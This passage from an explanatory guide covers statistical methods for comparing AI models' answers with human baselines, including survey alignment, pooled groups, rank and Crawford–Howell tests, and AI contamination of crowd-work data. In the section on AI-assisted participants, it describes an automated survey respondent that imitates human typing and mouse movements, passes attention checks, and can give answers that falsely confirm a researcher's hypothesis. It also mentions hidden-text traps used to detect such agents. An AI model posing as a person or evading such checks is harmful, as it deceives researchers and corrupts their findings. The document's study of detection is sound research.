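Santurkar and colleagues studied those disagreements within the United States. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and calculated how the whole US sample and 60 demographic groups had answered each one. For nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. They scored the match between a model and a group as

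1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers and N is the number of options. They averaged this over all the questions. On a four-option question where everyone chose "a great deal", a model that always chose the next option would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and a model that always chose "not at all" would score 0.

All 60 groups matched the US public as a whole better than any model did. For most of the models, the mismatch with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The scores for two of the models show how the closest group can change:

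| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

OpenAI trained ada only to predict text, and ada's answers were closer to those of poorer and more conservative people. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further on human ratings, was closer to richer and more liberal people. The choice of group determines whom a model seems to resemble, but it would not change which of these two models fits better, because ada has the higher score in every row. One reason ada scores higher is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so it could not match any group whose members disagreed.

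Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked a model trained by Anthropic 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model is a poor match for all three countries on this question, and saying that it "leans American" would hide how far it is from Americans.

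Durmus and colleagues also tried to make the model's answers resemble those of people in particular countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most like those of speakers of those languages. Asking how someone from a named country would respond worked better on average, but it could exaggerate that country's views. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. When the model answered as a Russian, it gave that option a probability of 74%.

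More recent work suggests that newer models show the same pattern. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model for moral and civic judgements in several languages and compared its answers with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model's answers varied with the language, but they still fitted WEIRD countries best and did not preserve the moral differences between countries. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, warn that a model can be skilled in a language without reflecting its speakers' values. They compare whole distributions of answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, which avoids the problem with national averages.

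*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compares five models' answers with the World Values Survey and uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters as a second baseline. A survey comparison alone would not show whether the answers are consistent with human rights, since a model could move closer to a country's majority and further from a right that the majority rejects.

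### Why a broader pool is easier to satisfy

Recruiting all kinds of people and combining their answers makes the sample more representative, but it also makes the test easier to pass.

Take two groups of equal size, with invented scores that follow a bell curve. The first group has a mean of 30, the second has a mean of 60, and both have a standard deviation of 10. (The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean.) The pooled mean is 45. The pooled variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds the variation within the groups to the variation between them:

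10² + 15² = 325

The 15 is the distance from each group's mean to the pooled mean. The square root of 325 is about 18, so pooling nearly doubles the standard deviation without changing anyone's answer.

The middle 95% of scores runs from about 10 to 50 in the first group, about 40 to 80 in the second, and about 14 to 76 in the pool. The pooled range is 63 points wide, compared with 39 for each group. An AI that scores 75 is inside the pooled range, although it is 4.5 standard deviations above the first group's mean, where practically nobody in that group would be.

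An AI that scores 45 looks even better, because it matches the pooled mean. Yet only 7% of the first group score 45 or more, and only 7% of the second score 45 or less. Pooling also loosens tests that set their margin in standard deviations, because half a standard deviation is 5 points in either group but 9 points in the pool.

The obvious remedy is to test the AI against each group separately, but the evaluator then has to decide how to combine the results. If the AI had to fall within both groups' ranges, only scores from about 40 to 50 would pass. Few people in either group would give those compromise answers, while 30 and 60, the most typical answers in the two groups, would fail. If the AI had to fall within at least one range, any score from about 10 to 80 would pass, which is even more lenient than using the pool. Reporting the results side by side is more informative, because readers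 can see that a score of 75 is ordinary in the second group and almost unknown in the first.

If an AI is supposed to stand in for a whole population, an evaluator can ask it to answer as a member of each group and compare its answers with that group's. Santurkar and colleagues did this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were imitating, but every model imitated some groups better than others.

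Testing by group takes many more people, because the medical guideline of 120 people for a reference interval applies to each group separately. Dividing adults by five age bands, two sexes and four levels of education makes 40 groups, which would need at least 4,800 people even if every group were the same size. In practice, groups differ in size, and a simple random sample would have to include about 6,000 people to find 120 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population.

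Passing every test also becomes less likely as groups are added. Suppose an AI imitates ten groups perfectly and has an 80% chance of passing each equivalence test. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising the overall chance to 80% would take about 1.8 times as much data from each group. An evaluator on a limited budget will usually do better with three or four groups that are likely to differ on the question than with every group the questionnaire records.

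### Averages, best answers and model drivers

An evaluator chooses both which people form the baseline and whether to compare the AI with their average, with individuals or with the best of them. The second choice can matter as much as the first.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks such as judging one's own knowledge and working out what other people believe. It also gave 153 of the questions to 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. The high-school students averaged 62.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the engineers 66.7. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9.

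The best model therefore scores about four points higher than the high-school students and about the same as the engineers, since a lead of 0.1 points is too small to be meaningful in a group of 12. The comparison also sets the best of 18 models against the average person. The best engineer must have scored at least as high as the engineers' average, and probably higher.

Li and colleagues conclude that human performance is tightly clustered while models are dispersed, because the three human groups' scores differed by an average of 9 points per task and the models' scores by 45. But each group's score is an average of 12 people. If people's scores are independent, the standard deviation of such an average is only 1/√12, or about 29%, of the standard deviation of individual scores. The three averages would lie close together even if the people in each group were very different.

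*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) gave the advantage to people instead. The test adapts a party game in which a player sees a list of words, one of them secret, and gives a hint. The hint should show an ally that the player knows the secret without revealing it to an opponent. For the secret word "hat", "rabbit" is a good hint. Other language models play the ally and the opponent, and a hint earns up to 100 points for helping the ally without helping the opponent.

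Avsian and Heck had three Mechanical Turk workers each write a hint for each of 117 secret words, then kept only the highest-scoring hint for each word. The selected hints averaged 59.2 points, compared with 34.9 for the best model under its ordinary prompt. Avsian and Heck describe the human figure as approximating an upper bound, but in their main results they label it only "Human Participants".

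A stricter measure shows how much the selection could matter. It counts a hint as a success only if the ally picks it out and the opponent's best guess is wrong. The selected human hints succeeded 54.7% of the time and the best model's hints 33.8%. If each worker had an independent 23% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 1 − 0.77³, or about 54%, of the time. A typical worker's success rate could be as low as 23%, below the model's, or close to 55% if the three workers mostly succeeded and failed on the same words. The published scores therefore don't show whether a typical worker beats the model. Keeping the best of three hints from the model as well would have made the comparison fair.

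British law on self-driving vehicles uses an above-average driver as its baseline. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles under which these vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that the average driver would be too low a standard because average drivers include people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. A human-range rule would be worse, since it would pass a vehicle that drove like a drunk person as long as enough drunk people were driving.

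The Law Commissions, which advise the government on legal reform, had considered two alternatives, a driver who never causes an accident and a level of safety better than the average driver's. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one. Industry respondents to a later call for evidence objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one.

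The careful and competent driver is hard to measure too. Crash records allow comparisons with drivers in general. For example, the Department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reporting 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. No similar record exists for careful and competent drivers, because nobody has separated them from other drivers. In public workshops commissioned by the Department, people described such drivers by their behaviour rather than their accident rates, and one participant suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark. That would replace the imagined person with a list of skills to check, which is effectively a criterion-referenced standard.

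### Fixing the choice in advance

An evaluator who picks the population after seeing the AI's answers can often pick the verdict as well. In the pooled example, a score of 75 fails against the first group and passes against the second group or the pool, and an evaluator could defend any of the three. The safeguard is to choose and justify the population first. Suppose a housing charity in Leeds wants to test an AI that advises tenants on disputes with neighbours. It could proceed as follows:

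1. **Write down the claim.** The charity might want to show that the AI's advice is within the range of what local tenants would tell a friend. This treats the AI as one more person and makes tenants the right population. A claim that the advice is legally sound would call for housing lawyers or a fixed legal standard, because many tenants don't know the law.
2. **Describe the people precisely.** "Humans" is too vague, and so is "online workers". The description should let another researcher recruit the same kind of people, so it needs their ages, location and language, the dates and the method of recruitment. It should also name anyone the method will miss, such as tenants without internet access.
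3. **Choose the groups.** If earlier surveys or a small trial suggest that private and council tenants see these disputes differently, the charity should report them separately and recruit enough of each. If it pools them, it should state each group's share of the pool.
4. **Treat people and AI alike.** The charity should decide whether it is comparing averages, individual answers or best answers. If it keeps the best of three human answers, it should keep the best of three from the AI.
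5. **Name a rival population.** Professional housing advisers would be a reasonable alternative here. The charity should commit to reporting both comparisons, even if the AI passes one and fails the other.
6. **Publish the plan before running the AI.** The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* imposes a similar order, since the government can't authorise any vehicle until the safety principles are in effect. If too few council tenants respond and the charity has to recruit differently, a dated plan lets readers see what changed and judge the reason for it.

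## Collecting human and AI answers that can be compared

The way people and the AI answer the questions can change the result of the comparison. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 67% right, and 13 of the models did better. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only six models did better.

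### Matching the conditions

People and the AI should get the same questions in the same words, with the same options. Kang and colleagues offered two possible answers to most questions. When they restored the original lists of up to five answers for some questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points and the models' by 18 to 26. An evaluator who gave people the long list and the AI the short one would make the AI look far better than it is.

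A question may measure different things in people and in language models, even when the wording is identical. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that researchers can't apply tests designed for humans to language models without adapting them. An evaluator who adapts a test for the AI should give the new version to people too.

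Stakes affect how hard people try. For *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked 100 people and ten models to describe a creature from another planet, then counted how many of ten features, such as its way of moving, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. People averaged 1.9, and the models averaged between 2.2 and 6.9. The people came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The researchers had advertised a five-minute task, but the median person took 11 minutes, which lowered the pay to about £6 an hour. Any omitted feature scored zero, so people who wrote only a few lines scored low. Better pay for longer answers might have narrowed the gap.

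In economic games, people often play for real money and the AI for imaginary money, which can make the AI look more generous than people. An evaluator can't pay a model but can ask a second group of people to play for imaginary money. The difference between the two human groups shows how much real money changes people's choices.

Time limits affect who stays in the human sample as well as how well people do. *Just Be Human* (2026), which tests ways to detect AIs posing as people, recruited 1,000 participants and dropped 86, including 43 who had taken more than 15 minutes. Some of those 43 had probably been distracted, but others may have been slow readers or careful thinkers. If slow people give unusual answers, dropping them narrows the range of human answers and makes it harder for an AI to pass.

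People and models should also answer the same number of times. In *AlienBench*, each person answered once, while each model answered the same prompt 30 times. Averaging repeated answers can hide strange behaviour. In the invented $100 game, the AI always gave $0 or $100, but its average was close to the human mean. A fairer test compares individual answers from people and models.

Asking people the same question twice is still useful because it separates slips from settled views. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested people and 46 models on everyday reasoning, such as what happens to soup on a table when someone turns on the stove. People who were asked a question again after getting it wrong tended to make the same mistake. A model that makes those mistakes is therefore matching a stable pattern in people's answers.

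A person filling in a questionnaire remembers their earlier answers, but a model has access to its own only if the evaluator keeps all the questions in one conversation. If each question starts a new conversation, a model might describe itself as a student in one answer and a pensioner in the next. Each answer could be within the human range even though no person would give both. The same setup prevents a model from retaliating in a repeated game, so it may look more forgiving than people.

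Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, shows how much memory helps an AI give consistent survey answers. The automated respondent started each survey with an invented age, income and home state, and the software fed its earlier answers back to it. Simulated respondents who reported higher rents also reported more bathrooms. Those over 65 reported an average of three children but no time spent at children's sporting events, because their children would have grown up.

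Models sometimes refuse to answer, and evaluators often discard the refusals or ask again. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) found that models refused less than 5% of the time, and reran those questions to show the models at their best. Rerunning questions is reasonable for estimating what a model can do, but it overstates how humanlike the model will seem to users. Suppose an AI refuses 20% of requests and 96% of its remaining answers are within the human range. It passes easily if the evaluator ignores refusals, but only 77% of requests (0.80 × 0.96) get an answer within the range.

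A refusal can also look like an ordinary answer. Westwood's respondent never agreed with two of the statements on a scale measuring desire for chaos, probably because its developer had trained it not to endorse antisocial views. An evaluator who counted only explicit refusals would miss this.

### When participants answer with AI

People who answer questions for money can save time by having an AI answer for them. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical research (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT, and it flagged between 15 and 21 of the 46 summaries they received (33% to 46%), depending on the threshold they set.

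Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific the following month. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that about 30% of the summaries came from AI. Telling people not to use AI and showing the text as an image, which made copying harder, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. The AI summaries were much more alike than the human ones, so they reduce the variety that a human baseline should capture.

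Contamination is especially harmful when the question is whether an AI answers like people, because it moves the baseline towards the AI. Suppose a share c of the participants submit answers from the same AI that the evaluator is testing. For a single numerical answer, the measured Wasserstein distance is then

measured distance = (1 − c) × true distance

With 30% contamination, the AI appears 30% closer to people than it is.

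Even a small share of participants pasting in AI answers can make a human range unreliable. In an invented example, 970 of 1,000 participants answer honestly and give between $0 and $50. The other 30 paste in the AI's answer, which is $80. The highest 2.5% is 25 answers, so the 97.5th percentile is $80. An AI that always gives $80 therefore passes, even though no person chose that amount.

Westwood showed that AI can complete a whole survey without a person. The automated respondent used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that verifies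 identities and tracks behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound, because Westwood didn't measure how often AI completes real surveys.

Two studies from October 2026 give better estimates. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents but almost no people. One checked for unnatural typing, and two used instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the seven online platforms, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

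The suspect answers changed the results. Mechanical Turk participants rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical (2.33 on average) than the in-person group did (0.86). After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, not significantly different from the in-person average.

Zhang and colleagues' tests may miss people who consult a chatbot while answering. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*) looked for such people by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the 712,930 submissions those workers had made to more than 127,000 studies. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. The true share of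 AI-assisted submissions could be higher, since most of the workers also used other AI services.

The 1% and 30% estimates are compatible, because people rarely need help to choose a number from 1 to 5, while summarising a medical paper is tedious work that AI does well. But multiple-choice questions don't prevent AI use. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or other short, fixed answers, and researchers paid for nearly all of them.

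AI can also influence people who don't use it. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, point out that participants may cooperate or trust differently if they suspect the other player is a machine. Removing AI-written answers would not correct this.

### Looking for AI among the human answers

Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and models made similar mistakes, and they worried that some of their 142 participants might have used AI. They measured how closely each person's answers matched the models'. If a group had submitted AI answers, the scores should have had two peaks, one for ordinary people and one for suspiciously close matches. They used Hartigans' dip test, which measures the gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. The gap was small (D = 0.031, p = 0.433),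 so they found no evidence of a second group.

The test takes little effort and needs no extra data, but it can easily miss a few AI users. If 3% of the participants had used AI, that would be about four people, too few to form a visible peak. The scores of people who used AI for only some of the questions would fall between the peaks. The test is weakest when people and models naturally answer alike, because the two peaks would then overlap.

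Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen told participants not to use AI, then checked the answers for signs that they had. They excluded two descriptions that contained formatting symbols and subheadings typical of chatbots. They acknowledge that they could not detect subtler use from the text. Anyone who deleted the symbols, or asked the chatbot for plain text, would have stayed in the sample.

Software does not reliably detect AI-assisted survey answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught text from people who used AI carelessly but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a particular respondent.

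Excluding too many people also causes errors. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents* (2026), matching participants to voter records made poll results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents. Excluding people for how they write is even riskier when the evaluator wants to know whether an AI resembles them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers had seen AI use in their studies, and they mentioned an AI-like writing style more often than any other sign. Excluding everyone who writes like an AI makes the remaining people look different from one. Typing patterns and hidden instructions are better grounds for exclusion because they don't depend on what a person answered.

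The effect of the remaining contamination depends on the claim. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen report that models' descriptions depart further from Earth animals than people's do. Any AI descriptions left in their human sample probably raised its score on this measure, so the real gap may be larger and their conclusion is safe. The same contamination would undermine a claim that an AI falls within the human range, because it makes the AI's answers more likely to fall within that range.

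### When the AI already knows the experiment

Language models learn from text that includes psychology textbooks, published experiments and discussions of both. A model may have seen the dictator game and its usual results thousands of times. A model that reproduces human answers to a famous experiment might not respond as people do to a new one.

Schröder and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took 30 short moral scenarios from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings had closely matched people's, and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning substantially. In one reworded scenario, a person who finds an expensive briefcase looks for its key instead of its owner. The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).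 Four models rated both sets ten times. They received the same instructions as the people, plus some example scenarios with ratings, which should have helped them.

The table shows how strongly each model's average ratings correlated with people's (1 is a perfect match) and how much its ratings shifted when the wording changed.

| Rater | Correlation, original | Correlation, reworded | Fall | Average change in rating |
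|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | – | 2.20 |

People's rating of the briefcase finder dropped from 3.4 to −0.5, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.7. GPT-4o mini also gave almost the same rating to a campaign to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners as to one for the wrongfully convicted. Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments, did no better than Llama.

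The original correlations are less impressive than they look, because most of the original scenarios were clearly good or clearly bad and a model could score well just by telling the two apart. People disagreed more about the reworded versions, but random error in their average ratings explains little of the fall in correlation. With about 187 people per version and a standard deviation of around 2 points, the typical error in an average is only 0.15 points.

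The models may have memorised the earlier study or relied on familiar phrases, such as "found an expensive briefcase". Both would produce the same pattern, so the experiment does not prove memorisation. Either way, a match on well-known questions is weak evidence of a match on new ones. All four models are now old, and newer ones may follow changes in meaning better.

Models' answers do sometimes still resemble people's when the wording changes. Studdiford and Lupyan also changed single words in their scenarios, and people and models often made mistakes on the same versions. When someone turned on the stove while coffee stood on the table, 79% of people correctly chose "colder" over "warmer" for the coffee. When the coffee was changed to stew, fewer than 1% chose correctly. Across these variations, the accuracy of one model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated only moderately with people's (0.40). An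 evaluator therefore has to test new versions rather than assume that the match will hold or fail.

A model may also work out what a study is for. Westwood reports that the automated respondent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that falsely confirmed it. Human participants sometimes try to please researchers too, but a model trained on the research literature may be better at guessing what they want. Westwood's prompt told the model to answer like a person, so the result doesn't show how often models adjust their behaviour in ordinary evaluations.

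To check whether an AI is relying on what it knows about a familiar game, an evaluator could disguise the game. For example, the dictator game could become a question about how to divide a bonus between two bakery shifts. The evaluator would give both versions to the AI and to people. If the AI's answers change much more than people's do, the familiar version is probably measuring what the AI knows about the experiment.

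### How researchers document human baselines

Readers can spot mismatched conditions only if researchers describe them. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. One stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution.

These gaps make some published scores hard to interpret. On V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 99%. People in *HumanVQA* scored 61% on a sample of the same questions, even with unlimited time and fewer answers to choose from. Some details may have been too small to see at the image size Kang and colleagues used. Without better documentation, readers can't work out what caused the difference, though Kang and colleagues stress that poor documentation does not mean the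 original studies were careless.

Reporting standards could help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for companies that test whether their models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. A company that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how it recruited them, how they performed, how it got them to do their best, and how their test differed from the AI's. A company without a baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Both should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the prompting methods and the number of runs.

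STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a company could follow it and still run an unfair comparison. The checklist also has no separate item for participants who use AI or for experiments that the model may already know. An evaluator who compares an AI with the spread of human answers should record at least the following:

- the exact instructions, questions, answer options and examples that each side received, and every difference between them
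- how the evaluator recruited and paid the people, and whether the money in any game was real
- time limits, the time people took, and the number of attempts on each side
- the model version, date, settings and system instructions, and whether each question started a new conversation
- refusals, skipped questions and invalid answers on both sides, and what the evaluator did with them
- the rules about AI use, the checks for it, and the results with and without suspect answers
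- whether the task or its results were public before the model's training, how many people had done something similar, and how both sides answered a new version

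## Testing an AI as if it were one more person

An evaluator who treats an AI as one more person needs to know how unusual its answer would be for a member of the reference population. Neuropsychologists face much the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy volunteers, and their methods also work well here.

Suppose 20 people complete a questionnaire about caution, scored from 0 to 100. Their mean score is 50, the standard deviation is 10, and the highest score is 69. The AI scores 72.

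### Percentiles and ranks

The simplest measure is the AI's percentile among the people:

percentile = 100 × (people who scored lower + half of those who tied) / n

where n is the number of people. The AI outscored all 20, so it is at the 100th percentile. This calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it describes only the people in the sample. If 14% of the whole population would score 72 or more, a random sample of 20 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

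A *rank p-value* takes the size of the sample into account. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population would rank at least as high as the AI did:

p = (1 + b) / (n + 1)

where b is the number of people who scored at least as high as the AI. If the AI were one more person, there would be 21 people, each equally likely to have the top score, so p = 1/21, or 0.048. The formula assumes that the people are a random sample and that the AI answered under the same conditions as they did.

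Without the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, p would be 0/20, which would imply that nobody could score 72. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) describes the same mistake in genetics, where researchers compare a result with random reshufflings of their data and often forget to count the real arrangement as one of the possibilities.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 19 people that is exactly 0.05, and with fewer, no AI can reach 0.05, however extreme its score. If unusually low scores would matter as much as high ones, the evaluator should double the p-value. The AI's result then becomes 0.095, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 39 people.

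Ranking answers by size, like checking whether they fall within the human range, misses answers that fall in a gap between human answers. In the $100 game, where 45 of the 100 people gave more than $25, an AI that gives $25 looks ordinary (p = 46/101, or 0.46). The evaluator can instead rank answers by how typical they are. Among the 101 answers, including the AI's, $25 is the only amount that occurs just once, so p = 1/101, or about 0.01.

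### The Crawford and Howell test

Ranks ignore distance, so an AI that scored 100 on the caution questionnaire would get the same p-value as one that scored 72. A test that Crawford and Howell brought into neuropsychology in 1998 uses the distance:

t = (x − mean) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

where x is the AI's score and s is the standard deviation of the people's scores. In the example, t = 22 / (10 × √(21/20)) = 2.15. The evaluator compares this with a t distribution with n − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.045. That is less than half the two-sided rank p-value, because the test assumes that scores follow a bell curve and the rank method does not.

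The square root accounts for two sources of uncertainty. One person's score varies around the population mean with variance s², and the mean of n people varies around it with variance s²/n. These add up to s²(n + 1)/n. Treating the sample's mean and standard deviation as exact would give a p-value of 0.028, which overstates how unusual the AI is.

Using the usual one-sample t-test is a worse mistake. According to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls*, it treats the single score as a constant. It divides by s/√n and therefore tests whether the human *average* differs from the AI's score. An AI that scored 55 would get t = 2.24 and p ≈ 0.04, so a paper could report that the AI differs significantly from humans, even though about 32% of people would score higher by Crawford and Howell's test. With a large enough human sample, the one-sample test would give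 a significant result for nearly every individual human too.

Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that Crawford and Howell's one-sided p-value is also an unbiased estimate of the share of the population that would score further out. For the invented AI at 72, the estimate is about 2.2%. The margin of error is wide in small samples. Rittmo and McIntosh give the example of DF, a patient with brain damage who was less prone than most people to a common illusion about the weight of objects. Compared with 28 healthy people, DF's score had a one-sided p-value of 0.048, so an estimated 4.8% of people would score lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12.5%. For the AI, the interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 9%.

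### When standard deviations mislead

Many studies skip the test and report only how many standard deviations separate a model from the human mean. *MindShift* (2025) gives language models an adapted clinical personality questionnaire and uses T-scores, which set the human mean at 50 and one standard deviation at 10 points. It counts scores above 70 as high. This scale is easy to read, but it can mislead if the human scores are lopsided.

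Suppose 90 people score 95 on a reasoning test and 10 people score 45. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 15. An AI that scores 76 is less than one standard deviation below the mean, but 90% of people did better. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses one standard deviation below mean human accuracy as a baseline for models. It acknowledges that this baseline can be generous because human accuracy was skewed in this way on many of the rules. GPT-4 and two smaller models scored above this baseline on one set of rules.

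Lopsided scores can also make an AI look worse than it is. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) assessed three models that accept images, treating them as if they were patients. It counted a score more than two standard deviations below the mean for healthy people as a "clinically significant" deficit. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had them on 16.

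Some of these tests had only five questions. Suppose 90% of healthy people answer all five correctly and the other 10% make one mistake. The mean is 98%, the standard deviation is 6 points, and anyone with one mistake is three standard deviations below the mean. The two-standard-deviation rule would diagnose a deficit in a tenth of healthy people. A percentile would avoid this by showing that one healthy person in ten scores that low.

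The overall finding is still convincing. If scores followed a bell curve, a healthy person would fall below the line on about one test in 50, but each of these models fell below it on at least 16 tests. The models also did much worse on simple judgements, such as comparing lengths, than on naming objects, and chance would not produce that pattern. The models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

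It also matters which standard deviation a study uses. In *Using AI to Replicate Human Experimental Results* (Illán Castillo and Valenzuela, 2025), 59 people and ChatGPT o1 rated 15 sentences, such as "The hours crawled by that afternoon", on nine scales from 1 to 7. This gave 135 differences between ChatGPT's rating and the human average. The paper reports that 71% of the differences were within one standard deviation and 96% within two, but the standard deviation appears to be that of the differences themselves rather than that of the human ratings. In any bell-shaped set of numbers, about 68% are within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. Doubling every difference would make ChatGPT much less humanlike without changing either percentage.

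To treat ChatGPT as one more person, Illán Castillo and Valenzuela would have to divide each difference between ChatGPT and the 59 people by the standard deviation of the people's ratings on that question. The largest difference was 3.9 points on a seven-point scale. Their rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence, but it shows only that ChatGPT and people ranked the items similarly.

### Allowing for error in the human range

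On a bell curve, the middle 95% lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. In the caution example, that range is 30.4 to 69.6, but another 20 people would have produced different limits. A *tolerance interval* allows for this by being wide enough that the evaluator can be, say, 95% confident that it contains at least 95% of the population. Engineers use these intervals in quality control and design tests (Young, 2017, *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*).

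For bell-shaped scores, the interval is the mean ± k × s. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, a software manual, gives an approximation for k whose main part is

k ≈ 1.96 × √(1 + 1/n) × √((n − 1)/c)

where c is the 5th percentile of a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The first square root allows for error in the mean and the second for error in the standard deviation. A further correction changes k by less than 1% in the examples here. With 20 people, c is 10.12 and k is 2.76, so the interval runs from 22.4 to 77.6.

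The AI's score of 72 is therefore outside the simple range and just beyond the 71.4 at which Crawford and Howell's test reaches p = 0.05, but well inside the tolerance interval. The three limits come closer together as the sample grows:

| People | Smallest two-sided rank p-value | Standard deviations from the mean at which Crawford and Howell's p = 0.05 | k for the tolerance interval |
|---|---|---|---|
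| 10 | 0.18 | 2.37 | 3.41 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 2.14 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.99 | 2.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.96 | 2.04 |

A tolerance interval is a sensible way to show that an AI is *outside* the human range, because a score is unlikely to fall beyond it just because of who took part. It is too lenient for showing that an AI is *inside* the range, and evaluators can make the test easier to pass by recruiting fewer people. With ten people and the same mean and standard deviation, any score from 16 to 84 would pass. To make a pass convincing, an evaluator should shrink the range until it probably contains no more than 95% of people. With 20 people, that range is roughly 34 to 66.

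If the scores don't follow a bell curve, the evaluator can use the lowest and highest human answers as the limits. The evaluator needs answers from 93 people to be 95% confident that these limits enclose at least 95% of the population.

### Averaging the AI but not the people

Evaluators often run a model many times and average its scores, while each person answers once. The people's scores then include variation from one attempt to the next, which averaging has removed from the AI's score.

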